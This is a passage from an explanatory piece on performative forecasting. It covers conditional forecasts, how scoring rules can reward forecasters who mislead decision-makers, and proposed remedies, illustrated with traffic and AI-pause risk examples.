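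Their remedy is to publish a separate forecast for each response. A forecast of "22% with a pause and 27.5% without" stays correct whichever response governments choose, under two conditions: the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else affects both the response and the outcome. If governments also react to their own evidence that alignment is hard, the second condition fails, and forecasters again have to choose whether to report 33% and 14% or to estimate the effect of the policy. The first condition fails if the forecast also affects the risk by another route, for example by persuading AI companies to be more careful without a pause. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may be hard to justify in practice.

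Even when the assumptions hold, rewarding accuracy can encourage forecasters to mislead. For example, if traffic on one road is hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a severe jam there. Drivers then take another road where traffic is easy to predict, the forecaster scores well on that road, and nobody finds out that the warning was false.

Suppose one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 25% of the time, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25, because 50% events are the hardest to predict. A forecaster who falsely gives the first option a 20% chance leads the decision-maker to choose the second, worse option, and has an expected squared error of 0.19. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

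Two solutions have been proposed. One pays forecasters according to how well the decision turns out, so that they want the decision-maker to choose the better option. The other estimates how far the forecasts were from the true probabilities, without penalising forecasters because an outcome was hard to predict. This second method needs at least two observed outcomes for each option. A hospital that treats thousands of patients could collect that data, but there may never be more than one worldwide pause in AI development. Forecasters could be paid by results for a single decision, but they might wait decades to see whether a catastrophe followed the pause, and even then nobody would know what would have happened without it.
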